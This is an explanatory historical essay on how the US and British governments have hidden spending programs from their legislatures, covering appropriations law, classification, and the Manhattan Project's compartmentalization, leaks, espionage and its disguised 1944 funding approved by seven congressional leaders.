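# How governments have hidden technology programs from their legislatures, from the Manhattan Project to frontier AI

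## How legislatures control spending, and what it means to hide a program from them

In most democracies, a government may spend public money only after the legislature approves the spending. Governments have nonetheless built major technologies, including the atomic bomb, with money that most legislators approved without knowing its use. Could a government use public funds to develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) in secret, and who in the legislature would know? The answer depends first on how money ordinarily reaches a program, because every method of concealment works at some point along that route. Most of the history comes from the United States and Britain, where the money follows different routes.

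### How money reaches an American program

A single sentence in Article I of the US Constitution governs withdrawals from the Treasury. Its first half, the Appropriations Clause, reads "No Money shall be drawn from the Treasury ...". An appropriation is a law that lets the government spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. Thomas Hungar and Michael Bopp, in the Heritage Foundation's *The Appropriations Clause*, trace the idea to the English Bill of Rights of 1689, which made it illegal for the Crown to raise money without Parliament's grant. Justice Joseph Story wrote in his 1833 *Commentaries on the Constitution* that without the clause the executive "would possess an unbounded power over the public purse of the nation".

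Congress normally funds a program in two steps. It first passes an authorization, a law that creates or continues an agency or program and sets its policy but provides no money (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). It then passes an appropriation, which permits the agency to sign contracts and make payments from the Treasury for specified purposes, usually within a specified period. The House (since 1837) and Senate (since 1850) require this order in their rules, but the Constitution does not, so Congress can fund a program that it never authorized. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive on Congress's behalf, holds that such an appropriation "in effect, carries its own authorization". This matters for secrecy because a program funded by appropriation alone can escape review by the committees that write authorizations.

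Annual appropriations acts have also become less detailed. In the nineteenth century they spelled out how agencies should spend the money. As government grew, Saturno writes, Congress moved to larger lump sums and relied on the authorizing laws to guide their use. An agency with a lump sum can choose among projects, and can more easily hide one.

Congress has passed laws restricting how agencies get and spend money. An 1809 law requires them to spend each sum only on the purpose for which Congress appropriated it. An 1849 law requires officials, with certain exceptions, to deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury, so that agencies cannot fund themselves from their own receipts. The Anti-Deficiency Act, which Congress passed in stages between 1870 and 1905, bars agencies from spending more than they have. GAO investigates "all matters related to the receipt, disbursement,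 and use of public money", but neither the executive nor the courts treat its opinions as binding.

The Constitution sets a low minimum for appropriations. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of a consumer-protection agency that draws its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote. The Court held that an appropriation need only identify a source of public funds and authorize spending for designated purposes. Congress largely decides how narrowly to describe those purposes.

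### The duty to publish accounts

The second half of the constitutional sentence, the Statement and Account Clause, requires the government to publish "from time to time" a "regular Statement and Account of the Receipts and Expenditures of all public Money". Story thought the two halves belonged together because Congress guards the treasure and the published account lets the people see what Congress has allowed.

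George Mason of Virginia had proposed an annual account, but the Constitutional Convention deliberately left the timing vague. James Madison defended the change at Virginia's ratifying convention, in a debate reprinted in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 5, Clauses 1--4*. He argued that accounts published at short, fixed intervals would be too incomplete for anyone to understand them or find errors. Mason and Patrick Henry objected that Congress could use the vague timing to keep spending secret forever.

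No court has stopped the government from keeping some of its spending secret. In 1967 a taxpayer named Richardson asked the government for the accounts of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). He received only the Treasury's general statement, and sued over a law that let the agency account for its spending with only a certificate from its director. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), Chief Justice Warren Burger ruled for a majority of the Supreme Court that Richardson had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because he had suffered no injury particular to him. Burger granted that if Richardson could not sue, arguably nobody could, but he took this as a sign that the matter belonged to Congress and the voters. In a footnote on the Constitution's requirement that the government publish accounts of public money, he wrote that the historical evidence was inconclusive but suggested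 the clause "was intended to permit some degree of secrecy".

That footnote decided nothing, since the Court never reached the merits. Telling Richardson to take his complaint to the polls also doesn't resolve it, because he was complaining that without the figures he could not judge what Congress and the executive were doing. Rosenthal (2015), in *The Statement and Account Clause as a National Security Freedom of Information Act*, argues that later rulings on standing would let voters sue to enforce the clause. On his reading, the government must presumptively publish each year whatever is material to the public's assessment of intelligence spending. For now, Congress decides how much the public sees, and often how much most of its own members see.

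### How money reaches a British program

In Britain, the government requests money and the House of Commons grants it. The Commons cannot consider a charge on public revenue unless a minister of the Crown has first sought it, according to the UK government's *Estimates Manual* (2011). Each department writes an Estimate, its yearly request to Parliament, and the Treasury publishes the requests together. Select committees of MPs examine them, and the chamber has three days per session to debate them, according to the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament. The Commons then passes a resolution, which has only political force, and a Supply and Appropriation Act turns it into law.

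That act usually passes in July, months after the financial year has begun. Parliament covers the gap by voting money "on account" in advance, typically 45 percent of the previous year's total, according to the Institute for Government's *Government spending*. MPs outside the government may propose cuts to the few Estimates chosen for debate but may never propose increases. The House of Lords can neither debate nor amend the bill. Approval lasts one year, under a rule that the Commons first applied in 1862–63 to stop departments from keeping surpluses to spend on something else.

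If a department spends more than Parliament approved, or spends money on a purpose Parliament did not approve, it must ask Parliament to approve the spending retrospectively in a Statement of Excesses. The breach also leads to a qualified opinion from the National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, and a report from the Public Accounts Committee, the Commons committee that examines departments' spending.

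The Commons vote on spending is a weak check. Charles Walker, then chair of the Commons Procedure Committee, said in 2017 that the House had authorized £638.6 billion over three days "with barely a mention" of the sums. A British government therefore has less need than an American one to disguise a figure before the legislature votes on it. The auditor and the committee that reads the audit are more likely than the vote to expose a secret program in Britain.

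### Who may know a secret

Executive officials decide what counts as secret. In the United States, they classify information at one of three levels according to the harm that disclosure would do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret (Congressional Research Service, *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*, 2026). Two categories have tighter limits. Sensitive Compartmented Information covers intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs cover particular projects with stricter access rules than their level normally requires.

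A security clearance is an agency's finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person is trustworthy enough to be eligible for secrets at a given level. To see a particular secret, the holder must also have a need to know, meaning that their duties require it. This second requirement matters a great deal because so many people hold clearances. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) reports that about 4.2 million people held one as of October 2019, almost 1.4 million of them at the Top Secret level.

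Members of Congress do not need security clearances. The Constitution fixes the qualifications for their office, and neither Congress nor the president can add a clearance requirement by ordinary law or order. By tradition, officials whose positions the Constitution prescribes are considered trustworthy once they take office. But members must still have a need to know. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, wrote in 2001 that members "are not inherently authorized to receive all classified information". Agencies provide the information Congress needs for its legislative work, for example to the committee that oversees the program. An agency can therefore refuse to show a document to a senator it considers trustworthy.

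Congress also limits what its own members can see. A representative who does not sit on the House Intelligence Committee must ask its chair for access to its files, and the chair decides in consultation with the senior minority member. The chair may grant full or partial access, offer a briefing instead of the documents, or refuse. The committee may forbid notes, and the executive may ask it to limit access. The House Armed Services Committee is more open on paper, since its rules provide access to any representative who asks and has a need to know.

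Staff are in a weaker position than the members they serve. They need a clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Each representative may have only two cleared aides, and no aide in a representative's personal office may have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information. Senators also get two, plus one more if they sit on certain committees, such as Armed Services. Committees have their own cleared staff, but the chair selects them, so a representative outside the relevant committee may have to assess secret technical information without an adviser of his or her own. Golan Rodgers, a former House subcommittee chief of staff, argued in a memo for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC) that Congress has hampered its own oversight with such limits.

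The executive also investigates the aides. Both chambers run security offices that handle applications, but ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) says that agencies such as the Department of Defense do the background checks and issue the clearances. An agency can therefore influence which aides help oversee it and how soon they are cleared. In fiscal 2019, an initial Top Secret clearance took 172 days on average, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases, which is nearly a quarter of a representative's two-year term.

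### Four degrees of concealment

"Hidden from the legislature" can describe quite different situations. Suppose a navy is spending $400 million on a network of seabed microphones to track foreign submarines, and its officials want to keep the network secret. They could do so in four ways, each of which would leave a different line in the budget.

Legislators do not know that a hidden program exists. The budget line reads "Harbor dredging and pier repair: $610 million", but only $210 million of it goes to harbors, and nobody reading the line has a reason to question it. The legislature has formally voted the money, but it has not agreed to the network that receives the other $400 million. Such a line is also hard to reconcile with the 1809 rule on purposes, unless Congress itself has accepted the disguise.

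When only the purpose is hidden, the budget still shows the sum, as in "Navy, special activities: $400 million". Any legislator can see that something expensive is going on, demand an explanation and move to strike the line, but cannot judge whether the money is well spent. American intelligence spending long fell between the two degrees of concealment. Most of it sat in the defense budget, "contained, but not identified", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*.

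Under a restricted briefing, only a few legislators learn the details of a program. The budget line might read "Program 14-C: amount and purpose supplied to the committee chairs and senior minority members". In some circumstances, US law lets the executive inform only eight members of Congress about a covert operation. This group, called the Gang of Eight, consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. The other legislators vote on trust, without those details. If their staff can't attend the briefing, the informed members may also have nobody to consult.

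The mildest degree of hiding is the silent committee, in which whole committees know about a program but may not discuss it on the floor, even if a colleague asks what it does. The public budget line reads "Undersea surveillance: see classified annex". The annex is the secret part of the budget, with the figures and instructions that the public text leaves out. Committee members can question officials and cut the money. Representatives swear not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules authorize, and the House Ethics Committee may investigate certain disclosures of intelligence. Senators take no such oath, but their Ethics Committee investigates leaks from the Senate Intelligence Committee.

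A program can pass through several of these degrees as it grows, and it can be hidden from a first-term member while one chamber's leaders receive restricted briefings on it.

### Reasons for secrecy and reasons for telling legislators

Officials defend concealment mainly as protection against foreign intelligence services. A budget line can reveal that a program exists, and a series of yearly figures can reveal when it moves from research to production. Officials also want to preserve surprise, since an enemy who learns of a new weapon early has time to build a defense. Another reason is speed, because debate can delay funding. The House first considered separating policy from money bills in 1835 because arguments over new laws were holding up the funds. The official grounds for informing only the Gang of Eight are similar: urgency, extraordinary circumstances that affect vital national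 interests, and the extreme sensitivity of the information.

The case against hiding programs starts with consent. Madison, in *Federalist* No. 58, called the power of the purse the most complete and effectual weapon the people's representatives could have, and a representative who does not know what a vote will buy cannot use it. Secrecy can also lead to waste. Rosenthal argues that secret spending can shield inefficiency and abuse from ordinary political accountability, and a program that no outsider reviews has nobody independent to point out that the work is late or pointless. Legality is another concern because executives do evade limits. Officials in the Reagan administration, for example, worked to get around the restrictions Congress had placed on funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Safety matters especially for new technology. If an accident could harm people outside the program,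 someone who does not depend on its success ought to be asking what could go wrong.

The need to guard against enemy intelligence and preserve surprise justifies secrecy from the public much better than secrecy from legislators. Congress has 535 voting members, while 1.4 million people hold Top Secret clearances. Defenders of restriction can reply that need-to-know rules keep the number of people who share any one secret small, and that 535 would be a large addition to a program known to 200. This is a fair reason to withhold a weapon's design or a spy's name, but a much weaker one for withholding a program's existence, cost and legal basis, which legislators need to know to vote on it.

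## Dividing knowledge inside the Manhattan Project

American officials developed many of their methods for hiding large programs, from legislators as well as enemies, while building the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime program to build the bomb, involved some 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what their work would produce. Its leaders relied above all on compartmentalization, dividing secret work so that each person knew only what their own task required. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), lists this among the practices that later secret programs adopted from the project, along with disguised budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

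President Franklin Roosevelt asked for "absolute secrecy" in a March 1942 note to Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the project's existence. The civilian committees that had run uranium research since 1940 already required strict compartmentalization, but mainly in research organizations. After General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, the Army extended it to almost everything the project did.

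### Groves's rule in practice

Groves wanted each man to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes the regulations that enforced this strict need-to-know rule. They limited even how much of a given secret an employee could have. Managers were to organize people into small teams, and no team could inspect or discuss another's work.

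The Army also broke up plant blueprints and distributed the pieces so that no one person could work out the whole. It barred manufacturers from making and assembling an item in the same place. When the production plants were ready to start, managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that outsiders could not easily guess what the materials were for.

Many workers didn't know what their plant made. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium for the bomb, officials gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Groves nevertheless claimed in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood* (2025), that everyone understood "his part in our total effort". The Oak Ridge workers could hardly have understood their part when they had been misled about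 what they were making, though they may have understood their instruments and instructions.

Security officers gave cover names to places, materials and people. Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, became Site Y, and plutonium became 94. Some people's cover names kept their initials. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, traveled as James Oberhelm. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, was A. H. Comas, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr was Nicholas Baker.

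Within each site, badges marked how much a person could hear. At Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, Y-12 (2014) recalls, each badge carried a letter from A to D. Workers with a D could discuss the project only with others who had a D, while those with an A could talk to anyone. Colored armbands showed which areas they could enter. Los Alamos used colored badges, which Wellerstein describes on his blog, Restricted Data:

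| Badge | Typical holders | What they could know |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Guards | No classified information, although they could enter technical areas |
| Blue | Clerks, warehouse workers | Classified but not technical information |
| Red | Technicians, secretaries | Some technical information, tightly divided |
| White | Scientists | Everything open to discussion at the laboratory |

The project also limited talk between laboratories. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could share. They allowed only exchanges that would help the work at both places and named the people who could take part. They barred several subjects, including production reactors, military weapons and schedules. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

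### The colloquium at Los Alamos

Inside Los Alamos, scientists talked far more freely. Groves had planned to put them in uniform but backed down when many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected. Oppenheimer insisted on free communication within the laboratory and accepted tight controls on contact with the outside in return. Under the rules he set in June 1943, people could read documents that would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. He urged everyone to think before speaking but did not regulate conversation.

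The laboratory also started a technical colloquium, which soon met every week. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves complained that the speakers discussed too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer answered that the meetings raised morale. They compromised by admitting the scientific staff and excluding others, such as technicians. Groves still forbade any discussion of production schedules or of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed that information for its work.

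### Keeping the subject out of the newspapers

Compartmentalization could not stop outsiders from noticing a fenced town in the desert, so the project also needed the press to keep quiet. The wartime Office of Censorship published lists of subjects that it asked newspapers and broadcasters to avoid. It could not fine anyone and relied on official rebukes. When Bush proposed adding atomic energy to the lists in February 1943, Groves and the head of Army intelligence feared that this would do more harm than good. Nathaniel Howard, a former Cleveland newspaper editor who worked at the Office of Censorship, persuaded them that nothing else would work.

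On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, the office's director, sent the request to all editors and broadcasters. He asked them to publish nothing about atomic energy or atom smashing, about military uses of cyclotrons or heavy water, or about eight named substances, including uranium and plutonium. Security staff eventually checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for violations.

Total silence would have been suspicious in some places. At Hanford, Washington, where the project built its plutonium plant, the Army had taken land from many residents, and some cases had gone to court. The Office of Censorship advised Groves to let local papers report such news as long as they did not reveal the plant's purpose or its connection to other sites. At Los Alamos, officers tried to keep the site out of the press altogether, and they censored residents' mail from December 1943. Minutes held by the National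 Security Archive also show the project's Military Policy Committee hearing a false story about Los Alamos that it would allow to leak to reduce curiosity in the area.

### Who in government did not know

Groves applied compartmentalization "to everyone, including members of the Executive Department, military personnel and members of Congress". Nobody was entitled to the secret by rank or office alone. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview, Part 4*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves recalled that Bush kept Roosevelt informed, and said he did not know whether the president ever inquired. As far as Groves knew, even the president's adviser Harry Hopkins was aware only that plants were being built, not of the details.

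Most members of Congress knew nothing about the project, though its leaders briefed seven congressional leaders in 1944, when the cost outgrew the Army's existing funds. Wellerstein finds that project leaders had a particular reason to fear Congress, which could have cut off the money or forced a public debate. Germany probably could not have stopped the project even if it had known about it.

As a senator, Harry Truman had dropped an inquiry into the Hanford site at the War Department's request. He became vice president in January 1945 but, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, still did not know the project existed when Roosevelt died on 12 April. Secretary of War Henry Stimson mentioned it to him soon after he became president, but did not describe it fully. On 24 April, Stimson asked him for a meeting about "a highly secret matter" (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*,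 1945). Stimson and Groves briefed him the next day, 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Leaks and rumors

Germany and Japan never got a spy into the project, though their scientists heard rumors of an Allied bomb program and German physicists suspected that one existed. The system worked against the enemies Groves had most in mind, but information still leaked constantly. FAS, citing the project's official history, reports that investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 on. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless. In 1943 investigators looked into several Protestant clergymen in the South who had preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium 235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

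Information also leaked through the press late in 1943, when several Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft system as saying that Oak Ridge was doing secret work on a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread widely.

Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, ranks an article in the *Cleveland Press* of 13 March 1944 first. John Raper, a columnist for the paper, wrote the story, headed "Forbidden City", after a vacation in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos, estimated its population at 5,000 to 6,000, and identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He reported local talk of huge explosions, and of mechanics who each did part of a job and passed it on unfinished. His guesses about the site's purpose included poison gas and a beam that could stop the engines of German planes.

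The article never mentioned an atomic bomb, but Wellerstein argues that a spy would have found it well worth following up. It named a theoretical physicist, which hinted at the subject, and it described divided work, which suggested that the subject was important. Col. Whitney Ashbridge, the Army commander at Los Alamos, wrote to Groves that thousands of local people had done construction work on the site and that rumors were all over Santa Fe. His security chief thought they could not have prevented the leak. Groves blocked further syndication, and the Office of Censorship stopped a follow-up in *Time*. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

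Other evidence Wellerstein found suggests that some outsiders came close to the truth. In early 1945 a visiting delegation of Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Alarmed officers looked for a leak, but the visitors said they had deduced what was going on. That February, Representative Albert Engel of Michigan wrote to Stimson that he had heard of a scheme for "breaking down the atom", and that "a barrel of it would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year". Engel thought such claims far-fetched. The story was roughly right, but without a briefing he had no way to check it. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites Wellerstein's conclusion that the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington.

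### What the Soviet Union knew

Soviet intelligence first learned of Anglo-American talk of a bomb in September 1941, a year before Groves took over, probably from a British official's private secretary. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov warned Stalin after noticing that British and American papers on fission had suddenly become scarce, a sign that the research had become secret.

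Counterintelligence officers caught some suspects at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, and employers dismissed them or the Army drafted them into harmless posts. The project's internal history claimed that such action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood (2014) notes in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that this was wrong. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British mission, was passing detailed weapons information from the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, an 18-year-old Harvard graduate when the laboratory recruited him, contacted the Soviets in the fall of 1944 and gave them data on implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb by compressing its plutonium. The machinist David Greenglass also spied at Los Alamos, and in 2019 historians confirmed a fourth spy there, the Army technician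 Oscar Seborer.

The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) estimates that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. Hall had approached the Soviets about six months before Truman learned what the project was. Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman told him in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force.

Compartmentalization kept out legislators much better than it kept out spies, because legislators had to ask for access, while Fuchs and Hall had it through their jobs. Project leaders also weighed the risk a scientist posed against the work he could contribute, and no member of Congress had such work to offer. In July 1943 Groves ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer, whose past Communist associations worried the security officers, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project".

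Groves had worried about the breadth of discussion at the Los Alamos colloquium, which staff scientists like Fuchs could attend. But Greenglass and Seborer were not scientists, and Soviet agents also collected material from Chicago, Canada and Britain. Stricter rules at Los Alamos might have limited what one spy could report, while hindering the work somewhat, but they would not have closed the other sources.

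### What the scientists objected to

Many scientists thought dividing knowledge slowed them down. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, writing that the policy meant working "with three hands tied behind your back". Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions of the project, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. Some senior insiders also had doubts. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more responsible people should be free of the restrictions, and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the Chicago–Los Alamos rules were too tight.

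Leo Szilard made the most serious charge against compartmentalization, telling a congressional committee after the war that it had kept scientists from realizing they could make enough uranium 235 for a bomb. They could have had it 18 months earlier, he said, but "the two two's were in a different compartment". This is probably a better argument against the earlier civilian rules than against Groves, because the government was already expanding toward large production plants by the spring of 1942, before Groves arrived. Szilard's estimate of the delay can't be tested.

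Groves held the opposite view. He wrote that his rule "greatly improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting", and that the project existed to make a product, not to satisfy scientists' curiosity. Some critics later partly agreed. James Franck, a physicist at Chicago, said in September 1945 that the Army officers had been unrelenting and had needed to be, but that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

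Groves's answer deals with efficiency but not with the scientists' other concern, that secrecy kept people from discussing how the country should use the bomb. Workers who did not know what they were making could not object to it, and voters and most legislators were in the same position. Bohr argued in July 1944 that only openness between nations could prevent an arms race. He met both Roosevelt and Churchill but persuaded neither. In the summer of 1945 Szilard circulated a petition inside the project against using the bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, declined to support it because he did not think it his place to tell the military how to use the weapon, but he wrote that he felt entitled to work for "lifting the secrecy at least as far as the broad issues" were concerned.

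Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls freedom from normal peacetime politics the "overwhelming advantage" of secrecy. That freedom let Groves spend hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven processes without defending them in public. It also left the decision whether to use the bomb to Truman, who had known of it for only weeks, and a small circle of advisers. On 2 August 1945 officials were still arguing in Stimson's office over whether to publish an official history of the project, and Truman did not settle the question until after both bombs had fallen.

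## How Congress paid for the atomic bomb without knowing it

Groves could hide the purpose of the work from his own employees, but he needed money from Congress to pay them. By the end of 1946 the government had spent $2.191 billion on the bomb. For the first four years officials used money that Congress had granted for broader purposes. In 1944 the project needed more than that, and officials told seven congressional leaders the secret so that the leaders would get disguised funding through both chambers.

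### Spending before asking

The first federal payment was $6,000, in February 1940. The Uranium Committee, a small advisory group, had recommended that the government buy four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. According to Atomic Archive, the payment reflected the importance of experiments at Columbia University, where the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were trying to produce a chain reaction in uranium. Nobody had to tell Congress about the payment. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) points out that the committee worked inside the Bureau of Standards, a laboratory that Congress had set up in 1901 to apply science to the national interest.

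On 9 October 1941 Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace to discuss British findings on a bomb. Roosevelt told him to find out whether the country could build one and at what cost, but not to start production without further permission. Roosevelt also indicated he would find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). That December the S-1 Committee, the Uranium Committee's successor, gave the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 to continue his work on separating uranium electromagnetically. OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, lists the five people who made broad policy on uranium at the time: Bush, his deputy James Conant, Wallace, Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff. Wallace presided over the Senate, but the group included no voting member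 of Congress.

During 1942 Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over the bomb project from his own agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. According to Atomic Archive, the Corps was chosen because the need for secrecy made one of the armed services a better choice and because the Corps knew how to build large plants. The Corps also spent so much that a new project barely stood out. In a passage of his memoir reprinted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal week*, Groves recalled that the Army at first expected the work to cost less than $100 million, which was less than its construction program spent in a week.

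That estimate was soon out of date. On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on the strength of Bush's report *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942), which itemized about $500 million. Bush also recommended that the president include at least $315 million for the project in his estimates to Congress early in 1943. Groves's later account suggests that officials never requested this money separately. He wrote that plans were changing too fast for regular budgeting, so the War Department gave the project money it already had, "as required". The government therefore committed to building the plants more than a year before any leader of Congress heard what they were for.

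| Date | Sum | Source | Who knew the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | Federal research money | The Uranium Committee and its sponsors in the executive |
| December 1941 | $400,000 | S-1 Committee | Roosevelt, his five policy advisers and the scientists involved |
| December 1942 | About $500 million, planned | Mostly War Department money already in hand | Roosevelt, his advisers and the project's leaders |
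| 1944 | $800 million | New appropriation, "Expediting Production" | The same officials and seven leaders of Congress |
| February 1945 | $1.2 billion, spent to date | "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production" | The same people; a House subcommittee heard the total but not the purpose |
| December 1946 | $2.191 billion, spent to date | Mainly the same two headings until July 1945 | Everyone, after August 1945 |

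### Two dull headings

Before July 1945, Groves wrote, most of the project's money came from two War Department accounts. "Engineer Service, Army" paid for the Corps of Engineers' work, and "Expediting Production," supervised by Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson, paid for faster manufacture of war supplies.

Both headings were real accounts that also had ordinary uses, which made them better cover than an invented program would have been. An outsider who asked what "Expediting Production" was for could get a true answer that left out the bomb. The headings were also vague. Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the New York Times, read the 1944 hearing report on the bill that contained the $800 million. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, she recalled a euphemistic paragraph about giving the armed forces modern equipment. The bill had a line for horses and donkeys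 for the campaign in Italy. Legislators discussed the training of cadets and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air forces, but not "Expediting Production".

The floor debates were no more thorough. Edmondson read the debates in both chambers and found that one senator objected to a provision he thought was unrelated to military spending, but nobody questioned the $800 million. She told Statecraft that she reads such bills as part of her job and that the phrase wouldn't have made her suspicious either.

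Officials may have broken the 1809 law that ties each sum to its purpose. They had a fair defense for the 1944 money, because a factory for bomb material arguably expedites the production of weapons, and the heading said nothing more specific. The earlier money is harder to defend. Edmondson believes officials took some of it from pools that Congress had technically meant for other things, though she does not know exactly how. A general fund for Army engineering covers building a plant more easily than it covers nuclear physics at Los Alamos. She knew of nobody who had later claimed that the government misused the money, though the legal question would have mattered much more if the bomb had failed.

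Groves complained that the project's size, its uncertainties and the need for secrecy "in the spending as well as in the getting" made his requests hard to justify. Hiding the money under other budget headings worked only as long as nobody asked why those headings had grown, and by 1944 the sums were too large for the War Department to cover from its existing funds.

### The meetings of 1944

Early in 1944 Stimson, Marshall and Bush met the three leaders of the House: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. Pry reprints Groves's account. Stimson went over the state of the project, what it had spent, what it had left and what it would need, and gave an approximate schedule for finishing. Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into American war plans. Bush described the science and what the weapon might do.

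These leaders received a proper briefing and approved the spending without reservation. They promised to do everything possible to get the money into the coming appropriations bill and said that the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation. Marshall's presence seems to have mattered a good deal. Rayburn later said that he had never heard of Bush before the meeting, but he ranked Marshall with Robert E. Lee.

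They then settled how to hide the money. The War Department would tell Rayburn in advance how its request would appear in the bill, and he would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would assure selected appropriators that they had discussed the matter with Stimson and Marshall, and tell them to let these items pass without questions. Other members of Congress would hear only a vague explanation of why the requests needed special treatment. The arrangement had no basis in House rules. It depended on appropriators trusting the Speaker and the minority leader, and because both parties' leaders vouched for the money, neither party had a reason to attack the other over it.

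The Senate meeting followed, with Majority Leader Alben Barkley, Minority Leader Wallace White, and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations, its chairman Elmer Thomas and the Republican Styles Bridges. Thomas's memoir contains a rare account by one of the legislators present, which Edmondson found and described on The New York Times podcast *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress*. Barkley telephoned Thomas an hour beforehand and told him not to let anyone know where he was going or that there was a meeting. Stimson told the senators that the United States was working on a bomb that could do as much damage as 10,000 tons of any known explosive, that the Germans were working on one too, and that whoever finished first would win the war.

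Senator Thomas, who had never heard of fission, was astonished. Stimson had presented the German program as the reason for haste, and Thomas could only take the secretary's word for it because he had no scientific adviser and was under orders not to tell his own staff.

Pry writes that Stimson, Marshall and Bush briefed all seven legislators. Edmondson, citing Stimson's diary, says that Marshall missed the Senate meeting because of another obligation, to Stimson's great disappointment. The diary is the better evidence, since Stimson wrote it at the time and had no obvious reason to invent the absence.

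Accounts also differ on how many legislators officials briefed on the bomb in 1944. Pry names seven, three from the House and four from the Senate, and Edmondson worked from a list of seven. The introduction to her Statecraft interview gives eight, and in conversation she said "seven or eight". None of these accounts names an eighth, so seven is the better-supported number. It excludes the few appropriators whom Rayburn and his colleagues were to warn off, who would have learned only that the budget contained something secret and important.

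When the New York Times presented Edmondson's research as a discovery in January 2024, Barton Bernstein, a historian at Stanford, objected that scholars had long known most of it and that she had made a number of errors. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) endorses his criticism and quotes it at length. The outline of the 1944 arrangement does not depend on her work, because Groves described it himself and Patterson referred at the time to the talks with the House leaders. Her main contribution here is the detail from Thomas's memoir and Stimson's diary.

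### What appropriators heard in closed session

In late February 1945, Patterson wrote to Stimson that getting money for the project while protecting its secrecy had been "a constant problem" (War Department, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, 1945). Groves's version is tidier and leaves the impression that the seven leaders took care of everything and the committees stayed silent.

When the department asked for new appropriations, its officials mentioned the project "in a general way" in secret sessions with the House subcommittee on military appropriations, and told members that the project required the large amounts under the two headings. Marshall and Patterson both testified about it off the record.

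Members of this subcommittee therefore knew that part of the money under "Expediting Production" was going to one very large secret undertaking. The line hid the project from the hundreds of members who voted on the bill without attending those sessions, but the popular story that only the seven knew of it is wrong.

Two weeks before he wrote, Patterson had appeared before a second House subcommittee, which handled deficiencies, or requests for money beyond the regular appropriations. "Expediting Production" had run short, and he wanted permission to move other War Department funds into it. In closed session, he explained that the Manhattan District needed the money and that its work was extremely secret, directed by the president and most important to winning the war. When asked about the cost, he said the department had spent $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several other questions,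 and the members showed no opposition.

These members had real power at that moment because the department could not move the money on its own authority. They knew the amount, $1.2 billion, which was more than half of what the bomb finally cost. But they could not judge whether it was too much, because nobody would tell them what it had bought.

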